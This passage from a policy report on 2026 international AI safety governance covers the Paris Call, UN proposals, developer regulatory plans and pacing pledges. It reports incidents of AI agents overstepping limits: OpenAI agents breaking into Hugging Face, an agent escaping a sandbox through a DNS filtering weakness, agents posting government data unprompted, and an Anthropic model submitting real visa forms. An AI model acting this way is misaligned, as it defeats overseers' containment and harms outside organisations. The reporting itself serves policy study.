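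Even so, the leaders went well beyond the Carolina Principles by treating frontier models as a separate class, asking for tests before release and putting an international institution on the agenda. The appeal is good evidence that several governments endorsed the American text without believing it was enough.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later France gathered about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a text that both governments and companies could sign. That text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia,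 Domyn and Black Forest Labs).

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussion. The text stayed open for signature, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but leaves out Sakana AI. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

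The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control, and to publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format. They promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Governments also accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The signatories promised to share timely information about serious incidents and agreed to explore whether they needed a new mechanism for this.

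Developers also made promises, the most useful of which is to have "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this stage, and both companies signed the Paris Call. The developers also agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse.

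The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company must be able to switch a model off, but no clause states when it must do so. In this respect the Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which the signatories cited as groundwork. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas that need immediate results, but Canada's copy omits the word from the same sentence. Canada's copy may be an earlier draft.

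In a video message on 23 November, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. That would turn the Brussels effect into a deliberate policy and give Google and Meta a strong reason to sign. But France could not impose this condition alone, because the EU's single market has common rules. The Call's present wording is also too loose to work as a legal test.

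The United Kingdom signed the new text, although it had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, partly for national security reasons. The new text covers cyberattacks, weapons and incident reporting, so the British explanation for that refusal now looks more convincing. After the meeting, Britain still wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). It could start from the Paris Call, but at the G20 it would also need the United States and China to agree.

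### Guterres's appeal

UN Secretary-General Guterres wants the work to include every country. He had warned in September against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). On 23 November, at a special summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, he asked member states to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include:

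- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country could put these into practice.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to finish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and wanted them to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should rest on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments held the makers to account.

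The list could describe either a treaty or a voluntary guide. Guterres was more definite about weapons that choose their own targets, and again demanded a legally binding agreement on them. The deadline fits the UN's calendar, since the next Global Dialogue and the review of the UN's AI bodies are due around then. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, over American objections, but its resolutions do not normally bind states.

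Guterres also came closer than most governments to taking a position on pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. He said in Bridgetown that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require a developer to wait whenever its safety work fell behind. He added that he did not want to stop innovation, and he proposed no speed limit or way to measure how far safety work had fallen behind.

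### Access and a voice

The number of leaders who raised AI at the General Assembly's high-level week grew from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Many come from countries that have no frontier developer and, until recently, had taken no part in the discussion. Of the 163 countries that sent delegations to the first Global Dialogue in July, Guterres said 111 had never taken part in talks on AI before.

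These countries want computers, skills and models that work in their own languages, and they want a say in the rules. More than 250 delegates came to Bridgetown, Xinhua reported. They called for more investment in the Global South and for regional pools of AI chips, so that each country would have at least a basic supply of computing power. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity.

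Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that safety and inclusion belong together because a government that cannot understand or supervise AI cannot protect its people. For example, the UN's scientific panel found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so funding local testing improves both access and safety.

Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. The switch would help if a model Barbados had bought went wrong, but not if an agent attacked from a laboratory abroad, so who pays is at least as important. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power alone, but Caribbean countries would have more if they bought models together.

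Some safety measures could reduce access to AI. Restrictions on open-weight models would take away the cheapest way for a poor country to run AI independently. Slowing frontier development need not reduce access, because most countries still have years of benefits to gain from existing models. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but should spread faster, especially in the Global South. These views are consistent if the limit applies to building stronger models and not to using existing ones. Poorer countries also care about catastrophic risk. Kenya, Moldova and South Africa signed the leaders' call, Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call, and the participants in Bridgetown supported an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. After the summit, Finland's ministry of transport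 emphasised sharing AI's benefits more fairly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

India and Brazil have more influence than most developing countries, and both care about technological independence. India's government subsidises computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups. Its approach to safety is voluntary, and its guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws, as the Carolina Principles do. Brazil puts more trust in law and in the UN. At a summit it hosted in July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for global AI governance with the UN at its centre. Neither India nor Brazil was among the first signatories of the leaders' call or the Paris Call.

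Canada is unusual in belonging to nearly every camp. It accepted the Carolina Principles and signed both the leaders' call and the Paris Call. Two Canadian organisations also backed the Paris Call: the developer Cohere and LawZero, the safety organisation that Bengio founded. Canada has asked for stronger common standards internationally than it had managed to pass itself, because its bill for a general AI law died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

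The table compares the main positions. The last column covers only what each party has publicly asked for or agreed to in the texts and speeches above.

| Actor | Preferred forum | Binding or voluntary | View on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | UN, plus its own proposed organisation | Binding at home, cooperation abroad | No request; stresses human control |
| European Union | Its own institutions, with wider cooperation | Binding | No speed limit, but can order a model's withdrawal |
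| Signatories of the leaders' call | UN member states, perhaps a new institution | Mandatory tests; legal form open | No request; warn that pace may outrun control |
| France | Paris Call, with the UN | Voluntary now; Macron wants a market condition | No request; developers must be able to shut models down |
| United Kingdom | G20 in 2027 | Common standards; legal form open | No request |
| Canada | G7, G20 and UN | Mandatory tests; legal form open | No request |
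| India | Broad summits | Mostly voluntary | No request; wants wider access |
| Brazil | UN | Favours law at home | No request |
| Barbados | UN | Wants liability and a "kill switch" in contracts | No request; wants control over models it buys |
| UN Secretary-General | UN | Independent oversight; legal form open | Capability should not outrun safety |

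## What standards and institutions have AI developers asked governments to build?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want the US government to test the most capable models before release, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. Anthropic would let the government block the release or reverse it later, while OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer. Other companies have asked for less. Meta and Nvidia mostly want governments not to intervene, and Google DeepMind favours a private watchdog under federal oversight. Internationally, OpenAI's main request is for technical standards that each country could adopt or ignore, which is milder than Altman's warnings to the Security Council might suggest.

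### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI made five main proposals between May and September 2026.

| Date | Proposal | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| May | A US-led global body that includes China | Agree on safety benchmarks, exchange information about risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses |
| 2 June | A federal law and a stronger CAISI | Test models before release and penalise companies that break reporting duties, but not block a release |
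| 1 July | A US-led international forum | Help set standards and gain access to models by following them |
| 9 September | Mandatory national rules and compatible international ones | Enforce safety requirements and agree with others on when development should slow or stop |
| 21 September | Shared technical standards | Put the standards into its own law, or decline to |

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described OpenAI's May proposal as a formal framework for leading governments. China's membership would keep the United States and China, which have the two largest AI industries, talking about safety even when relations between them were poor.

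Altman added an incentive in the Financial Times on 1 July. His forum would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models, and said the forum could protect developers from commercial pressure to race. Access to frontier models would be valuable to most countries, though less so to China, which has its own developers. But the forum could offer it only with Washington's consent, since the United States had just restricted two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had agreed to release its next ones first to partners the government approved.

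OpenAI's September standards paper, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, proposes using existing institutions. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the standards work would go through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China is not on that list. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements".

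The standards could cover how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI already does on its own inside a company. They could also specify which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and set common severity levels for incidents.

A severity scale could be useful soonest. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that, the weekend before the paper came out, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Notification will not work well if one government treats an escaped agent as an emergency and the other as a software fault. An OpenAI official told Curi that the company wanted the standards to cover incidents in tests as well as in the real world.

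OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. For example, a standard might call for secure storage of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Appia's criteria could list the evidence an assessor should ask for. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says it hopes this will help national institutions trust one another's work.

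OpenAI's later proposals deal more directly with training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally these documents would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous.

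By 1 December Altman and OpenAI had also called for shared limits on how far new systems can exceed human abilities. At each threshold a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not settled where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

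### Should the government be able to block a release?

OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), contains the company's most detailed plan for a public institution. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them.

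Suppose CAISI found that a new model broke out of closed computing environments in one test out of five. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend stronger safeguards, but the developer could publish the result, explain why it thought the risk acceptable and release the model the next day. Under the framework Amodei proposed in June, which he compared to aircraft testing, the government could block the release, or order the company to withdraw the model if the danger came to light after launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, calls a power to block or reverse releases "a sharply different answer".

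An evaluator without that power could still influence a developer. Customers might avoid a model with a bad report. Injured people could use the report in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger, and OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using a frontier model that had skipped a recognised evaluation, though it does not require the model to have done well.

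OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent the long delays that Sacks warned the G20 about, but it would also let Congress weaken the tests by underfunding CAISI.

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the science is young, and without settled tests an inexperienced agency with a veto could mistakenly keep a useful model off the market. Amodei's approach makes more sense if companies under commercial pressure are poor judges of their own risks. The report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in supports his view. OpenAI's version has the least force when a developer wants to go ahead despite a bad result, which is when an evaluation matters most.

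In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI and revoke the licences of companies that broke its rules. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Under either plan, tests before public release would come too late to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's blueprint partly covers the earlier stage by having CAISI-certified assessors periodically examine how developers use their strongest models internally, how they monitor them and how close they are to recursive self-improvement.

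### Which incidents should companies report?

In June OpenAI proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would probably not have covered the July break-in. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a wider duty that would include development and testing. If a model got past another organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

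Existing laws leave gaps in incident reporting and investigation. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Another case came to light in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department said its systems were never compromised, so Lehane's proposed duty would probably not have applied. A regulator would still want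 to know about the case, because the model had acted in the real world when its developer thought it was practising.

After that disclosure, the White House said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that its AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to alert the federal government. Washington has therefore accepted part of what the developers ask for, at least within the United States, but Altman also wants warnings to reach other countries.

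### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September, during its presidency of the Security Council, France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio was due to speak first, followed by Altman, then Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by remote link, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

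Altman asked for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge. These would let countries compare their evidence and check whether others were complying, Stanciuc reported. Altman also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels linking governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. If testers in Singapore discovered that a model could attack power station software, for example, they could warn operators elsewhere before criminals learned of it.

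He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that would stop nearly all frontier training, because nobody can prove that the risk is zero. His practical standard was looser and required a strong case for human control before training begins.

Dario Amodei asked countries at the UN Security Council to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first request as a ban on AI bioweapons. That request may be the easiest to agree on, since a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons. But the treaty has no inspectors, so verification would still be a problem.

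Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio, though he saw two main dangers, loss of control and the concentration of power, and Bengio saw three. They disagreed more about the remedy. Stanciuc reported that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, two days after OpenAI had written that its standards would not be licences. The power to block releases that Amodei proposed is closer to what Bengio wants. Bengio also complained that the companies admit the risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and called the race between them a product of their own choices.

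Three weeks earlier, in Chapel Hill, Altman had told the G20 ministers that countries should adopt AI or they would fall behind. The two messages are compatible if the earlier one is about using existing models and the later one is about training new ones. OpenAI had not changed its policy between the meetings, since it had already asked for mandatory evaluations in June. But Altman would have done more for frontier standards by pressing for them in Chapel Hill, as Hassabis did. The ministers there were about to endorse a text on regulation, while the Council could not set binding standards without American consent.

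### The other developers

Hassabis's proposed watchdog has attracted support from rivals. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Like Hassabis's proposal, it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join that authority, which can fine or expel them. A voluntary AI body could also expel a member, but the developer could keep training models. Lehane wanted to start anyway, "with or without government support", and said industry standards should add to federal law, not replace it.

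Meta's position is further from Anthropic's. Zuckerberg asked the G20 not to restrict open-weight models, whose release a government cannot reverse. A law like the one Amodei wants would have to identify dangerous open models before release, or ban some of them. OpenAI's position is between the two. Lehane wrote that frontier rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost and control, well below the frontier. That leaves the hard case of an open model that does reach the frontier, which a rule based on capability would cover like any other model.

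Huang's advice to leave hypothetical harm alone would rule out most tests for loss of control. Nvidia also disagrees with OpenAI about export controls on chips. OpenAI's blueprint includes stronger controls to protect America's advantage in compute. Huang, whose company would lose sales, called such controls a failure in 2025.

Musk's position is harder to classify. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for very large models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In Chapel Hill Musk criticised European technology rules, although xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

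Hugging Face has reasons to want both openness and caution. Its business depends on people sharing models, and Delangue told Congress in 2023 that open development spreads the economic gains and lets outsiders examine AI systems. But the company was the victim of OpenAI's agents, and signed the Paris Call.

### How far are the developers from Washington?

OpenAI's standards paper would have the United States lead, put CAISI at the centre and let each government decide what to make law. It did not ask for the kind of new global structure that Kratsios rejected at the Council. Apart from the attention to frontier risks, its approach is close to that of the Carolina Principles. Altman's July forum would be harder for the administration to accept, because it would be a new body with some authority over American companies.

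OpenAI also shares the administration's concern with speed and national advantage. Its *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for a framework that "lets us test quickly but rigorously" and for standards that could become a model for democracies. These aims are in some tension with OpenAI's proposal to bring China into a global body.

The administration and OpenAI both want federal policy to override state laws on frontier safety, but on different terms. The administration supported a moratorium on state AI laws before Congress had passed a national safety law. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports overriding state laws once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access in testing for dangers to national security.

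Until Congress acts, OpenAI backs some state laws. In September it endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on choosing independent organisations to assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors;
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots;
- AB 1864, which would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards, so that they are less likely to supply material for a weapon.

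Lehane said that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities.

The developers disagree most clearly with Washington about whether rules should be mandatory and how fast AI should be developed. The White House Accord is voluntary, while OpenAI and Anthropic both want mandatory federal rules. OpenAI also wants governments to set common conditions for slowing or stopping development. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government measures that change companies' incentives and help them coordinate on pace. Trump has said he does not want to stifle the technology's growth. Amodei's position is even further from the administration's, since the power to block releases that he proposes resembles the "FDA for AI" that Sacks rejected.

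### Do the proposals protect the companies that wrote them?

Critics have long accused the leading developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of it in 2023. Sacks accused Anthropic of it in 2025, adding that the company was using fear to get its way. The economic argument is that regulation protects large companies from competition if only they can afford to comply. An audit that costs a few million dollars a year hardly matters to OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business.

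OpenAI answers that the rules would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and would exempt start-ups and researchers far from it. Lehane adds that these laboratories largely write their own rules now, so public standards would reduce their power. Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in the leading companies and should support developers of both open and closed models. Replying to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

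An exemption addresses the charge about start-ups better than the charge about large rivals. Several parts of OpenAI's blueprint would help the company. Export controls would hold back Chinese developers, and the ban on government use of unevaluated models would exclude competitors that had not undergone a recognised test. A single federal law would spare OpenAI any stricter state rules on the same risks, and the evaluation deadline would limit how long testing could delay its releases.

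Other parts of the proposals would burden OpenAI, which would have to publish government findings about its models' dangers, pay for annual audits and face penalties for breaking its safety duties. Lehane's notification rule would have applied to OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face. Self-interest therefore explains the details of the proposals better than it explains why OpenAI asks for mandatory rules at all. A rule can also serve OpenAI's interests without being bad, since pre-release testing could benefit both the public and a company that is already good at it.

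Critics have better evidence in the companies' political activity. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 to oppose what it saw as excessive AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that OpenAI now lists among those it has supported. Brockman gave the money as an individual, but legislators could reasonably wonder whether his donations or OpenAI's statements better reflect the company's position.

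Governments can use the companies' expertise without letting them decide the final wording. Analysts writing for Brookings argued around the start of July that the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI's September standards would be enforceable only in countries that chose to make them law.

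## Have AI developers shown that they are ready to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work without waiting for rivals or governments. OpenAI halted the training of its latest models twice between July and September 2026, and Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models from November to January. But each company decides for itself when to start again, both kept releasing models, and neither has promised to stay slow if its rivals speed up. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, while Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

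The effect of a slowdown depends on what a company slows. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of that model, but the company's engineers can still use the model to build the next one. Postponing a training run still lets research into better methods continue. To slow recursive self-improvement, a company has to limit the research itself or the use of AI in that research.

### The calls of September

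Some people inside the companies wanted a slower pace before their chief executives asked for one. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no company had solved alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

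Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He said that the people building these systems believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. On 11 September Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, published his reasons for leaving. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

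Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis had also agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), though *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) describes his support as more cautious.

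Altman's endorsement was more valuable than Musk's because only Altman attached a promise to his. Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Trump rejected the idea almost immediately. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. Altman defended it at the Security Council the following week.

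### What did Amodei promise in September?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also thought the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

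He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive people, so researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, which makes extra time more useful.

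His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

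Anthropic committed only to the first step. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Amodei gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, as an example. OpenAI promised to take the same step. The second and third steps depend on other companies and governments.

The September promise let outsiders watch Anthropic but did not slow it down. Outside access is still useful, because evaluators who see a model during training can find a badly secured test before an agent escapes from it. But slowing down, the commercially risky part of the plan, was conditional. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which is true only if competitors slow down too.

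*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic statement that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that was missing. Downes doubts that the proposed measures address the danger Amodei described.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first halted development of its models in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of concerns about cybersecurity, Berkowitz reported. It halted development again on 25 September, less than two weeks after Altman endorsed pacing.

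*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, describes the incident that led OpenAI to pause frontier model training again. On 20 September, an agent looking for information inside a sandbox tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a weakness in how the sandbox filtered DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

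OpenAI stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with software tools. ChatGPT and its other public products continued as usual. The company said it would abandon the training run involved and start a new one with more safeguards, because the agent had escaped even though the training already penalised such behaviour.

The quick alarm suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July, when its agents were active at Hugging Face for days. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had also upgraded its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but that the upgrades were not enough to contain the agents.

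On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case, they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again.

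On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI will accept a commercial loss for safety. OpenAI released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long for a replacement.

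### Anthropic's delay and its "speed limit"

Amodei went further on 30 November. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

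Unlike OpenAI's two halts, the decision was not forced by an incident, according to Amodei. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had made other changes as well:

- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. This delayed some launches.
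- It moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
- It began working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September.

The most novel change is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones, though its researchers can still use older models. The wait gives people time to study the new model before it influences the next one.

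In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a US federal law with a longer wait. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, so the researchers in the example would wait until 30 April or 30 May. The law would also require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models, even those a company uses only internally. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

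*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The estimates come from the group's model of how fast AI could take over AI research. "Throughout" means a developer would keep applying the wait as its models improved.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
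|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and all the figures are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If a company could decide that a new version was not a real advance, it could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

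Still, the comparison suggests that the waiting period may matter more than the postponement of pretraining. It also weakens the complaint that the postponement gives away America's lead, since progress is delayed by only the few days gained for safety.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They propose limits on how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, whereas a waiting period would limit the speed of development. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

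They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

OpenAI did suggest a common measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text; the lower the score, the better the prediction. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

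Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute while they are still training a model, so a limit based on it could apply before the model is finished. But perplexity is an indirect measure of danger, because later training with reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of text. Companies would also need to use the same secret test text, because a model trained on that text would predict it unusually well.

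### Which pledges can outsiders check?

The table covers the main promises that the two companies made between September and November.

| Promise | Does it depend on others? | Timing | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | No | Work had begun by 30 November | The evaluators can see a great deal; the public depends on what they report |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | No | No date in Altman's promise | Whether it names evaluators and gives them access |
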